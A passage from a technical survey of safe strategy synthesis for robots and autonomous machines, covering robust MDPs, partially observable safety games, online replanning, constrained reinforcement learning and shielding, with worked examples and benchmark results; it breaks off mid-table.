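An engineer who doubts a probability can replace it with a set of values. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) defines a *robust MDP* as an MDP in which each action in each state has a set of possible distributions over the next states, instead of a single one. In an *interval MDP*, the set contains every distribution that keeps each probability between a lower and an upper bound. A robust strategy has the best worst-case result over the set. Finding one amounts to playing a game against nature, the imaginary player who also redirected the vehicles in the warehouse study. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the least favourable distribution.

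The value iteration step from the first section gains an inner maximum:

new V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + maximum over allowed P of Σ P(s′) × old V(s′) ]

The synthesiser can find this maximum without trying every distribution. It gives each next state its lowest allowed probability, then hands out the remainder to the most expensive states first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose an action can lead to three places:

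| Next state | Cost still to come | Allowed probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Busy corridor | 5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Blocked corridor | 10 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.65. Of the remaining 0.35, the blocked corridor gets 0.15, which raises its probability to the upper bound, and the busy corridor gets 0.2. The expected remaining cost is then 4.5. With probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, which are also within the bounds, it would be 3.55.

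For the delivery robot, suppose the chance of a collision is between 1% and 4% on the short route and between 0.05% and 0.4% on the long one. In the worst case, both are at their upper bounds. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, the 1% limit becomes

0.04x + 0.004(1 − x) ≤ 0.01

so x can be at most 1/6. The robot may take the short route only one time in six, and its average trip rises from 5.6 minutes to 6.5. In exchange, the limit holds for every pair of values in the two ranges. If the original estimates of 2% and 0.1% were right after all, the robot runs a risk of about 0.4%, less than half of what its owner allowed.

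This calculation treats the two probabilities as independent, so both can take their worst values at once, which can be too cautious. If a single group of people uses one corridor or the other, only one route is at its worst at any time. The robot could then take the short route 24% of the time, and its average trip would take 6.3 minutes. However, He and Parker note that finding the worst case is often intractable when the errors in different parts of a model are linked, so most methods assume the errors are independent.

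### Where the ranges come from

Ranges can come from confidence intervals. An engineer counts how often each outcome follows an action and calculates which probabilities are compatible with the count. If the robot collides on 8 of 400 trips by the short route, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. Five collisions in 3,000 trips by the long route give an interval from about 0.05% to 0.4%. Learning the ranges in the example from experience would therefore take about 3,400 trips and 13 collisions. An engineer would probably use data from simulations or near misses instead, which introduce their own errors.

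A 95% interval can miss the true value one time in twenty, so about 50 intervals may be wrong in a model with 1,000 estimated probabilities. To be 95% confident in all of them, the engineer can raise the confidence level of each to 99.995%, which makes every interval wider and the strategy more cautious. The final guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, all the intervals are correct, and if they are, the risk is at most 1%.

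Giving probabilities as ranges does not protect against an outcome missing from the model. He and Parker require the model either to exclude an outcome or to give it a lower bound above zero, so a listed outcome can become more likely, but no new outcome can be added. If none of a robot's first 100 trips ended with a fall down the stairs, the data are still compatible with a 3.6% chance of such a fall per trip, but a model that omits the stairs treats that chance as zero.

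### Small errors over long missions

He and Parker mainly study *concurrent stochastic games*, in which the players choose their actions at the same time, without knowing each other's choices. They add ranges to these games. If two players have directly opposed goals, nature sides with the opponent. He and Parker prove that the result is the same whether nature commits before or after the players choose, so the program can solve nature's problem once per step instead of once for every pair of strategies.

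The tests of the method used existing benchmark games, modified so that every uncertain probability could vary slightly up or down. In models with up to 2 million states, games between opponents took at most about twice as long to solve as they did with exact probabilities. One of the largest games took less time than with exact probabilities because its values converged in fewer iterations.

Games in which each player has its own goal are much harder to solve. A pair of strategies may be an equilibrium under one set of probabilities but not another, so the program has to check each candidate pair against every set. For two robots crossing a 12 by 12 grid, this raised the solving time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

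The robots' results also show how small errors build up. The synthesis maximised the sum of the two robots' chances of reaching their goals in time without crashing. When each probability in the model could be off by 0.01, the guaranteed sum fell from 1.55 to 1.50 on a 4 by 4 grid, a loss of 3%. On a 12 by 12 grid it fell from 0.49 to 0.40, a loss of 18%. Longer routes have more steps at which errors can reduce the chance of success, so an error that hardly matters in a small test may matter a great deal in a full-sized mission.

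### How many wrong moves a strategy can survive

A machine sometimes fails to carry out the action its strategy prescribes, for example because a gust of wind pushes a drone sideways or a motor does not respond. Engineers often have no reliable probability for such events, and a model in which gusts can occur at every step may rule out reasonable routes.

Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, instead count the disturbances a strategy can withstand. They define its *breaking point* as the smallest number of overridden decisions that can make it miss its requirement. In their example, a drone can fly to its target close to some trees or keep its distance from them. Both routes work perfectly in calm air, so an ordinary synthesiser does not favour the one farther from the trees. However, a single gust can cause a crash on the route close to the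 trees but not on the other.

The warehouse robot from the section on removing unsafe actions shows that the number of wrong moves needed to break a guarantee depends on the requirement. Its safe strategy takes the corridor and never falls. If a fault sends it up the ramp instead, it has about a 1 in 900 chance of falling off the ledge. That one wrong move breaks the rule "never fall", but a 1% limit on falls holds however many wrong moves the robot makes, because it can reach the ramp only from the dock.

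The number of disturbances can vary between runs, so Grover and colleagues give an average and a worst-case count. In one example, the machine must reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. An opponent limited to one disturbance per run cannot prevent this, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But an opponent that always overrides the first decision, and only occasionally a later one, can prevent it with an average of 1.1 disturbances per run. The average suits machines that face frequent disturbances, but it can hide rare situations in which very few disturbances are enough to cause a failure.

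Calculating the average breaking point of a given strategy takes polynomial time. Known methods for the worst case may take exponential time, and the most resilient strategy may have to keep track of how many disturbances have happened. The method also treats all disturbances equally, so a light gust counts as much as a failed motor. Grover and colleagues leave weighting disturbances differently for future work.

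### Remembering what the sensors no longer show

A machine that can observe its whole state needs no memory to stay safe, because the safe region determines which actions are allowed in each state. It may need memory if part of the state is hidden.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes a robot that approaches a wall with two doors, one between altitudes 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. In each step, the robot moves forward one unit and can rise or sink by up to one unit. It starts seven steps from the wall, at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6. After the first step it passes a beacon, which reports the robot's altitude with an error of either +1 or −1, and the robot never learns which.

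From then on, its sensors show only how far away the wall is. A strategy that used only the current reading would make the same moves from every altitude and hit the wall from most of them. The robot therefore has to store a number, *w*. It sets *w* to the beacon's reading, adds each later move, and steers until *w* is between 1 and 2. It then gets through safely, although it can never determine which door it used. If the error was +1, the true altitude is *w* − 1, and the robot passes through the lower door. If the error was −1, the true altitude is *w* + 1, and it passes through the upper door.

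The standard way to find such a strategy is to track a *belief*, which is a list of possible states. Ajdarów and colleagues used the same kind of list to keep robots with limited sensors from running out of charge. The machine can always access its own belief, so the synthesiser can treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary game. However, if a hidden altitude can take any real value, there are infinitely many beliefs.

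Whether an algorithm can always find an answer depends on the model and the requirement. For an absolute ban in a finite model, the belief method always works, although it may take exponential time. If the requirement is a minimum probability of success with no time limit, the problem is undecidable even in a finite model, so no algorithm can solve every case. With infinitely many states, the problem is undecidable even for an absolute ban and even if the machine can observe everything.

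Pan and colleagues' tool, Verena, searches for a short description of the beliefs that matter. It examines safe runs of a few steps and computes the belief after each one. A beacon reading of 1.5 means an altitude of 0.5 or 2.5, and a reading of 2.5 means 1.5 or 3.5. These beliefs have the same form, so Verena replaces the reading with a variable, *w*, to get "the altitude is *w* − 1 or *w* + 1", and the strategy uses *w* as its memory.

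Verena then solves a safety game over the possible memory values, using the same repeated deletion that finds a safe region. In each round, the strategy chooses a move, the environment chooses a sensor reading, and the strategy chooses a new memory value. The new value must cover every state that is still possible, so the strategy cannot appear safe just because its memory omits a dangerous state. If the game has no solution, the description may have been too vague, and Verena tries again with longer runs. For instance, a description that places the altitude between *w* − 1 and *w* + 1 is also true, but it is too vague because when *w* is 1.5, the range includes an altitude of 1.5, where there is solid wall between the doors.

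Verena solved 29 of 30 test problems with real-valued states and actions, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. The problems covered drones, mobile robots, a lander with an unreliable touchdown sensor, and internet congestion control. Ten of the 30 have no safe strategy, which Verena has to prove. Most strategies needed little memory, with a median of two variables in addition to the latest sensor reading. Pan and colleagues built the problems by extending earlier models because no standard test set existed. The tool handles only linear arithmetic, and its search may never end.

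A strategy that uses memory also relies on an assumption about the sensors. The robot is safe only if the beacon's error is close to +1 or −1 and all its moves have the intended size. If the error is +1.6, a robot with *w* at 1.5 is at an altitude of −0.1, below the lower door. An engineer can model a wider range of errors, but if the range is wide enough, no safe strategy exists.

### Switching between strategies prepared in advance

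A strategy can also become outdated while the machine is using it. Computing a new one may take too long, so *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (Bharadwaj, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) prepares several before the mission starts. In the paper's example, a service robot has to keep meeting a person who may be in any of three rooms, and must never run out of battery. During the mission, the robot receives updated probabilities of the person being in each room. Each prepared strategy is the best for a particular set of probabilities, and all of them satisfy the mission and the battery rule.

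Switching freely between correct strategies can make a mission fail. A robot in a hallway between two rooms, for example, might turn around at every update and never reach either room. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore allow a switch only after the robot has met all its recurring goals under the current strategy, and only in a state from which the next strategy can guarantee the mission.

They also limit how much time the robot loses by using a strategy made for slightly different probabilities. In an invented example with two rooms, strategy A takes 2 minutes to find the person in room 1 and 8 minutes in room 2. No strategy can reach room 1 in less than 2 minutes or room 2 in less than 3. If the person is in room 1 with probability *q*, the average times are

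- strategy A: 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*)
- lower limit for any strategy: 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.9, strategy A takes 2.6 minutes and the lower limit is 2.1, so the robot loses at most half a minute. When *q* is 0.5, the gap is 2.5 minutes. That probably overstates the loss, because the lower limit assumes that the robot can go to both rooms first.

The updates in this method affect only how quickly the robot finds the person. If someone locks a door that all the prepared strategies rely on, every strategy may fail. The strategies guarantee that the robot will follow its rules as long as the environment satisfies certain assumptions, so the guarantee no longer applies once the environment violates one of them.

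### Replanning during the mission

Nobody can plan in advance for every obstacle a flexible surgical needle might meet, because the surgeon doesn't know exactly what lies in the tissue. *Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles* (Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues, 2021) uses Uppaal Stratego to plan a path to the target and replan it during the insertion. The model treats unexplored tissue as safe, so the patient's safety depends on detecting danger in time.

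The warning comes from the force on the needle, which rises steadily as the tissue deforms over the last 5 to 6 mm before it ruptures. If the needle strays too far from its predicted path, the software updates the model and computes a new strategy. If the force indicates danger, or if no strategy exists, the software pulls the needle back along the path it took in, which is already known to be safe, and plans again from there. If the needle is back at its starting point and there is still no strategy, the attempt has failed and stops.

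Lehmann and colleagues prove that the needle never enters critical tissue, provided that a warning zone surrounds every critical area and is wide enough for the needle to stop in. With a sensor error of up to 3 mm, a 5 mm zone may leave as little as 2 mm for stopping, which the needle crosses in 0.4 seconds at 5 mm per second. A vulnerable structure that caused no rise in force would give no warning.

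Lehmann and colleagues tested 29 combinations of settings, with 20 runs for each. The needle reached the target in 88% of runs with randomly generated needle paths, but in 68% with paths measured on a real needle. Some runs fail in both cases because the method doesn't find every safe plan, but they attribute part of the lower success rate to their simplified model of how the needle moves. The needle also pulled back more often with the measured paths, about three times per run compared with 0.6. The reported results cover success, pullbacks and time, but not entries into critical tissue, so the evidence for safety is the proof, which depends on its assumptions.

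Replanning everything after each surprise is often unnecessary. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2025) describes a method for planning work in a Portuguese vineyard, where people harvest grapes, robots monitor the vines, and either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. The plan must have at least a 0.95 probability of success while keeping fatigue and battery use low. An ordinary planner first finds a workable plan, ignoring chance. A search algorithm then varies that plan, and a model checker calculates each version's probability of success, fatigue and battery use. The result is a set of Pareto-optimal plans.

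When a task fails or a requirement changes, the software tries the cheapest repair first:

1. Switch to another plan in the Pareto set.
2. If the original plan is still workable, repeat the search for good variants of it.
3. Otherwise, plan again from scratch.

The first repair is quick, but it relies on success probabilities calculated before anything went wrong. In the vineyard model, a robot has a 97% chance of taking a good photograph at each attempt and may retry up to ten times. If failures are independent, a single retry raises its chance to 99.9%. But if a photograph fails because the camera is broken, retrying doesn't help. If two robots each had to take one photograph, both would then succeed only 94% of the time, missing the required 95% unless a worker took over.

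### Adding a goal halfway through

Sometimes the instructions change while the world stays the same. Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch a parcel from the store, take it to a customer, and cross the loading bay at most once. It has already collected the parcel and crossed the bay when its owner asks it to visit the charger as well. If the synthesiser started afresh with the original and new instructions, the robot would go back to the store for a parcel it already has, and it would be allowed to cross the bay a second time.

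*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) handles a new goal that arrives during a run by evaluating the original goal from the start of the run and the new goal from the moment it arrives. The automaton for the original goal already records what the robot has done, so the synthesiser keeps that automaton in its current state. It then builds an automaton for the new goal, combines the two, and solves the resulting game. If a strategy exists, it achieves both goals whatever the environment does.

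A new goal therefore cannot weaken an old guarantee. If the new goal conflicts with an old one, the synthesiser reports that no strategy exists, and someone has to decide which goal to drop. Synthesis with the added goal is as hard as ordinary synthesis in the worst case, but saving the automata helps considerably in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues also tried rewriting the original formula to describe what remained and building a new automaton from it each time, but this was too slow to be competitive.

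### While the computer is still working

Computing a new strategy takes time, and the machine has to do something in the meantime. What it can safely do depends on what has changed.

If only the goals have changed, the old strategy is still safe, and the robot can keep following it while the synthesiser computes a new one. In that time, however, the robot may use its only permitted crossing of the loading bay just before the new strategy needs it. Solving the game identifies every state from which both goals are achievable, so the software can at least check whether the robot is still in one of them before switching strategies.

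If the world has changed, the old guarantee may no longer hold, and the machine needs a fallback that is safe regardless of the change. The needle's fallback is to stop while the computer works out a new strategy, which takes 2.4 seconds on average and up to 7. A needle that kept moving at 5 mm per second would travel 12 mm in the average case, about twice the width of the warning zone. Stopping is safe only while the tissue stays still, and Lehmann and colleagues have yet to include movement caused by breathing. A drone in the air or a car in traffic can't simply stop where it is, so its engineers have to prepare an emergency manoeuvre in advance and make sure it is always available.

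When software replans under a limit on the probability of harm, it also has to carry forward what remains of that limit. If it applies a fresh 1% limit every time, ten replans can bring the total risk close to 10%.

### Robots in the field

Experience outside the laboratory is the best test of a model. The office and care-home robots mentioned in the first section, from the STRANDS project, provide some. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) reports four deployments totalling 2,545 hours of operation and 116 km of travel, with 43 continuous runs averaging just under 60 hours each.

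A run ended when the robot failed and could not recover, or when an expert had to step in without the robot asking for help. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. A firmware update later fixed the fault. A model of corridors, doors and travel times would not normally include such a failure, so no strategy computed from it could have allowed for one.

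Long runs alone are weak evidence, because a robot that does nothing can easily keep running. The project therefore also measured how active its robots were. They averaged only about 46 metres per hour, including time spent standing still. The earlier CoBot service robots covered 1,006 km in 1,280 hours, but they could not recharge themselves and each run lasted hours at most.

There is much less evidence on underwater vehicles. For the trial mentioned in the first section, Kwiatkowska and colleagues don't say how much better the synthesised strategies performed than the hand-designed ones, or how often the vehicles failed.

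Neither the hours nor the comparison shows whether missions succeeded as often as the models predicted. FormIDEAble's test did compare predictions with outcomes, but in a second simulator rather than a real building. The check would be simple for a robot that works for weeks. If its planner predicts a 95% chance of success for each of 1,000 independent tasks, about 950 should succeed, and a total below 936 or above 964 would suggest that the model is wrong. Predictions of rare accidents are much harder to check. If the predicted collision risk is 0.1% per delivery, the robot should have about one collision in 1,000 deliveries, but zero or even three collisions would also be consistent with the prediction.

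## Can strategies learned by trial and error be held to safety constraints?

If a model is too large to solve, or nobody knows its probabilities, a program can learn a strategy by trial and error. Engineers can hold such a strategy to safety constraints, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the method. Putting the constraint into the training objective usually brings average harm close to a limit by the end of training. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can also prevent harm during training, but someone has to know beforehand what is dangerous.

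### Finding out what is unsafe

A widely used simulated humanoid robot produces 376 numbers at every step. Even with only two possible values for each number, there would be more than 10¹¹³ combinations, far too many for value iteration. In reinforcement learning, the strategy is therefore usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into a probability for each action. Training runs the strategy many times and adjusts the network to make actions with better results than expected more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the basis of most of the experiments below, also limits how far each adjustment can change the strategy.

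Without a model or a list of forbidden actions, the learner can discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know that its short route has a 2% collision risk. It would make 50 trips on average before its first collision, and it would need several collisions to estimate the risk with any precision.

Training in a simulator makes these collisions harmless. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration (avoiding failures while learning) from safe deployment (ensuring the finished strategy meets its requirements). A simulator removes most of the need for safe exploration, but it helps with safe deployment only if it resembles the real machine.

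### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to train under a limit relies on the Lagrange multiplier, which acted as a price for risk in constrained MDPs. The learner doesn't know the right price in advance, so it adjusts the price during training. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, gives the objective as

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − b)

Here J_r is the expected reward of strategy π, J_c is its expected harm, b is the limit and λ is the multiplier. One update changes the strategy to increase L. Another changes the multiplier:

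new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured harm − b))

The multiplier rises while the strategy causes too much harm and falls while it causes less than the limit allows.

For the delivery robot, let the reward be minus the number of minutes and the limit a 1% collision risk. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the step size is 1,000, and the robot switches to the best strategy after every update. The robot starts with the short route, whose risk is 0.01 above the limit, so each round adds 10 to the multiplier. After 16 rounds the multiplier reaches 160, just above the threshold of 158 minutes per collision, and the robot switches to the long route. That route's risk is 0.009 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 9 to 151, and the robot switches back.

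From then on, the robot takes the short route in about 9 rounds out of 19, the proportion at which the rises and falls cancel out. Its risk averages 1% over these rounds, as it did under the best mixture of the two routes, but in any single round it is either 2% or 0.1%. If training stops in a round with the short route, the finished strategy breaks the limit on every trip. The first 16 rounds also broke the limit, so the average over all of training is above 1%.

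A neural network changes its probabilities gradually and may settle near the mixture, but the multiplier can keep fluctuating. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that see through a camera, reports that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed close to the limit, but these fluctuations kept it from meeting the limit consistently. It also often had the lowest rewards. The PPO-PID variant damps the fluctuations by also adjusting the multiplier for the current excess and how fast it changes. The Sauté variant adds the remaining allowance of harm to the learner's observations, so the strategy can become more careful as the allowance runs out.

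*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a multiplier to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and rescales their differences in reward and harm separately before combining the two. Rescaling a single combined score would lose information about the relative sizes of reward and harm.

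### How well do learners keep to a limit?

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, an agent has to push a block to a goal without entering hazard zones. Each method trained for 500 million steps, with ten repetitions. A strategy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

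The table shows the number of tasks on which each method stayed below that limit and the results for the easiest version of the block-pushing task.

| Method | Treatment of harm | Tasks below the limit (of 24) | Block-pushing reward | Block-pushing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 64.5 | 227.7 |
| PPO-Cost | fixed penalty | 12 | 26.9 | 150.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | self-adjusting penalty | 23 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
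| PPO-PID | damped self-adjusting penalty | 19 | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 47.7 | 26.7 |
| FOCOPS | constrained updates to the strategy | 20 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| CRPO | alternates between reward and safety | 14 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Sauté | remaining allowance as an observation | 6 | 41.7 | 244.3 |

The fixed penalty worked on seven of the eight easy tasks but on only two of the eight hardest. A penalty weight that is high enough in one setting can be too low in another, as it was for the delivery robot on a busy day. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty, met the limit on all eight of the hardest tasks. In block-pushing, the two methods earned almost the same reward, but the fixed penalty led to more than eight times the cost.

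A count of tasks below the limit can be misleading because it ignores how far a method exceeds the limit and how well it does the task. All five of PPO-PID's failures were narrow, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while the fixed penalty's worst cost was 418. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk without using some of its legs, five methods met the limit, but their robots hardly walked. None of the five earned a reward above 0.1, compared with 15.6 for ordinary PPO.

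The limit is also lenient for many purposes. Several tasks add a fixed cost for each step with a violation, so an agent can break the rule repeatedly in every episode and still count as safe. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the limit for PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised it.

Results measured at the end of training also leave out earlier violations. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods during training on the easiest tasks. In block-pushing, all four noticeably exceeded the safety limit because they first had to discover what was unsafe. In a task where a humanoid must stay below a speed limit, P3O's final strategy met the safety-cost limit, but its average cost over all of training was more than twice that limit.

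The rewards depend heavily on settings unrelated to safety. In a shorter test with three repetitions, restricting PPO-Lagrangian to smaller changes per update raised its block-pushing reward from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just below the limit. Its low rewards in the main comparison may therefore be due as much to tuning as to the safety constraint.

### Shields before and after the choice

A shield keeps a learning machine inside the safe region, the set of states from which it can always avoid harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the learner has chosen and, if that action would take the machine out of the safe region, replaces it with one that keeps it inside. If the learner ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked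 safe one.

Replacing an action after the strategy has chosen it can distort learning. Suppose a car's strategy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, but the shield rejects acceleration, so the car always brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out that the learner receives no information about the rejected actions and updates its strategy as if its own probabilities had produced the safe ones. The update would therefore use a probability of 0.1 for braking, when the actual probability was 1.

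The 2023 method avoids this by including the shield in the action probabilities. It multiplies each action's probability by the estimated chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The learner updates this combined strategy, so its updates account for the shield's effect.

This reweighting does not enforce a limit. If the delivery robot prefers the short route with probability 0.8, its shielded probability is

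0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.797

The collision risk hardly changes, because both routes are nearly always safe. The method has a strong effect only when one action is much more dangerous than the others, such as driving into a cell that a pedestrian occupies.

A shield also needs knowledge that an ordinary learner doesn't need. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists three sources: a model of how the machine moves, a set of states already known to be safe, or an outside supervisor. It suggests shielding a learner early in training and gradually removing the shield as the strategy becomes safe on its own. Removing the shield would give up its guarantee just when the machine goes into service, so this approach suits cases where the shield is too cautious or too slow to keep.

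### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield based on the safe region leaves the delivery robot at its depot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available. Let the risk of an action be the lowest probability of harm that any strategy can achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

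When δ is 1, only the safest actions remain. When it is 0, the shield blocks nothing.

Suppose the robot must leave its depot. The safest action is the long route, with a risk of 0.1%. If δ is 0.5, the shield allows any risk up to 0.2% and blocks the short route. It allows the short route only when δ is 0.05 or less. If the robot may also wait without risk, the lowest risk is zero, so the shield blocks both routes for every positive δ. A shield that instead allows risks up to a fixed number of percentage points above the lowest risk avoids this problem.

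Neither version limits the total risk of a run. For example, a robot might face ten crossings, and at each one it can wait for a gap without risk or cross immediately with a 1% chance of a collision. A shield with a tolerance of one percentage point allows it to cross immediately every time, because the robot could still wait at all the later crossings. If it never waits, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

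Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both enforce a probability limit and allow every safe strategy. In a simplified version of their example, a fair coin sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and an action that always causes harm, and the limit on harm is 50%. A strategy that takes the harmful action in only one room meets the limit, but a strategy that takes it in both causes harm every time. The shield has information only about the room the agent has reached, so it can't distinguish these strategies. It has to block the harmful action in at least one room, which interferes with the strategy that takes the harmful action only in that room, even though that strategy meets the limit.

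Heck and colleagues also construct shields that give up one of the two properties. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about what the agent would have done in branches that didn't occur. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield based on the safe region. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best. Its guarantee is weaker, and in the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third kind starts restrictive and permits more actions as new situations arise, but only while the whole set of permitted strategies stays within the limit. It is safe throughout and much less restrictive, but may have to store many past situations.

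### Shields against penalties on the same task

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) compared a shield against fixed and self-adjusting penalties in a simulated city. A car earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger of two maps also has a military zone that the car must always avoid. On the smaller map, the car has a 0.3 probability at each step of failing to respond and repeating its last move, so braking at the last moment may not work.

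The strategy chooses a direction, and the car drives that way to the next junction. The shield estimates the chance that the stretch will be safe by multiplying the chances that each step will be safe. If each of ten steps is 99% safe, the stretch is about 90% safe. Because the future steps are uncertain, the shield learns this estimate from experience. It then reweights the directions as the 2023 method reweights single actions.

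On the large map, preliminary tests of the two kinds of penalty gave these results. Return is the reward discounted for the length of the trip, and each violation ends an episode.

| Training method | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, six sizes from 0.1 to 1 | 0 | 139 to 147 |
| Lagrangian, smallest step size | about 0.61 | 817 to 864 |
| Lagrangian, largest step size | 0 to 0.16 | 206 to 350 |

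With a fixed penalty of any size, the car never learned to reach the goal. The safe route is a long detour, and the car probably learned that driving led to penalties before it found the goal. With a self-adjusting penalty, it either reached the goal after hundreds of violations or had fewer violations and usually failed to reach the goal.

In the main comparison, the shielded learner also reached the goal consistently, with 83% fewer violations than the best Lagrangian setting. When it learned its safety estimates before training, it had almost no violations. On the smaller map, all the methods found nearly optimal strategies, but the shield reduced violations by about 80% compared with either kind of penalty, and by 99% when it used safety estimates learned beforehand.

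These figures probably leave out the experience of dangerous stretches that the shield needed beforehand to learn its estimates. The shield also had correct rules and perfect sensors for the cells next to the car. It cannot firmly guarantee safety, because its estimates can be wrong and reweighting rarely removes a dangerous action completely.

A shield can improve performance because the learner wastes fewer attempts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid where an opponent tries to catch the agent. Without a shield, the agent received a penalty of 1 each time the opponent caught it and never learned an effective way to escape. With a shield that ruled out capture, the agent could concentrate on reaching the goal. In a second grid, with slippery ground beside lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout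 training.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares shielded PPO with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, another constrained learning method. The shielded learner stayed within its probability limit throughout training and converged in at most 100,000 steps. The other two seemed to learn the limit, but neither reached a high reward in every test. Shielding avoids wasted attempts, but it can't remove a conflict between the mission and the safety rule. In the media streaming test, where safety and reward conflict, the shielded learner's final reward remained below zero.

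Some shields learn their model as they go. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates an MDP during training and updates the shield from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns how the machine moves and how uncertain those predictions are. Once these models were well calibrated, the shielded learner committed no safety violations in the tests, and in seven of ten cases it earned the highest reward among the methods that were always safe. Before calibration, the shield relies on a model that may be wrong, so these methods shorten the dangerous period but do not eliminate it.

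### Splitting a shield into parts

For a robot with limited sensors, a shield has to track every state the robot might be in, which soon becomes too much work as the model grows. To keep this manageable, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into overlapping parts and computes a smaller shield for each.

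In their example, a robot crosses an 8 by 8 grid with five traps. It can tell whether it is in a trap or at the goal but cannot otherwise observe its position, and it sometimes moves two cells instead of one. The researchers divide the grid into quadrants. Each quadrant's model includes the neighbouring cells the robot could enter next, so its shield can block moves into a trap just across the border. If the robot might be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow.

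With the model split, the combined calculation for a 16 by 16 grid took 1,504 seconds instead of 6,314. On a 20 by 20 grid, the new method took 27 minutes, while the ordinary method exceeded its time limit of about 28 hours. Carr and colleagues claim an improvement in scale of two orders of magnitude. But where they report the number of states for both methods, the largest model that only the new method could handle is about five times the size of the largest one that the ordinary method solved. The number of possible sets of states grows much faster, so they may have used a different measure.

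They then trained learners with and without shields:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning | Successful runs after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Combined smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The smaller shields slowed learning slightly. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with the smaller shields, 90% with a single shield, and 25% with no shield.

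The proof shows that no permitted action leads to a forbidden state, but not that the robot always has a permitted action. Near a border, one shield might allow only a left move and the other only a right move, which would leave the robot stuck. The guarantee fails if the real robot can make a move that the model omits.

### Testing the finished strategy

SMC-ES takes a different approach. It lets the learner fail in simulation as often as necessary and issues a certificate only for the finished strategy. The name combines statistical model checking with evolution strategies, a search method that makes random changes to a neural network's parameters, compares the results and moves in the direction that did better. The procedure has three steps:

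1. Choose a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
2. Search for a strategy that has no safety violations in any of these scenarios and whose lowest reward is as high as possible.
3. Test the strategy on new random scenarios. If it fails, add the failures to the set and return to the second step.

The procedure ends after a long enough series of tests without a failure. Curcio and colleagues set both error levels to 1%, so the certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a reward below a stated minimum.

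For a single series of tests, 459 successes in a row would be enough, since a strategy that fails in 1% of scenarios has a chance of 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 0.01, of passing them all. The procedure may test many strategies, which raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but this hardly matters in practice because Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 successes in a row. A strategy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios would pass such a test less than once in 20,000 attempts.

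The method was tested on six simulated robots that earn more reward for moving faster but must stay below a speed limit. The certified strategies had no violations in the tests. The table compares their results with published PPO-Lagrangian results from 2023.

| Robot | SMC-ES reward | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian violations |
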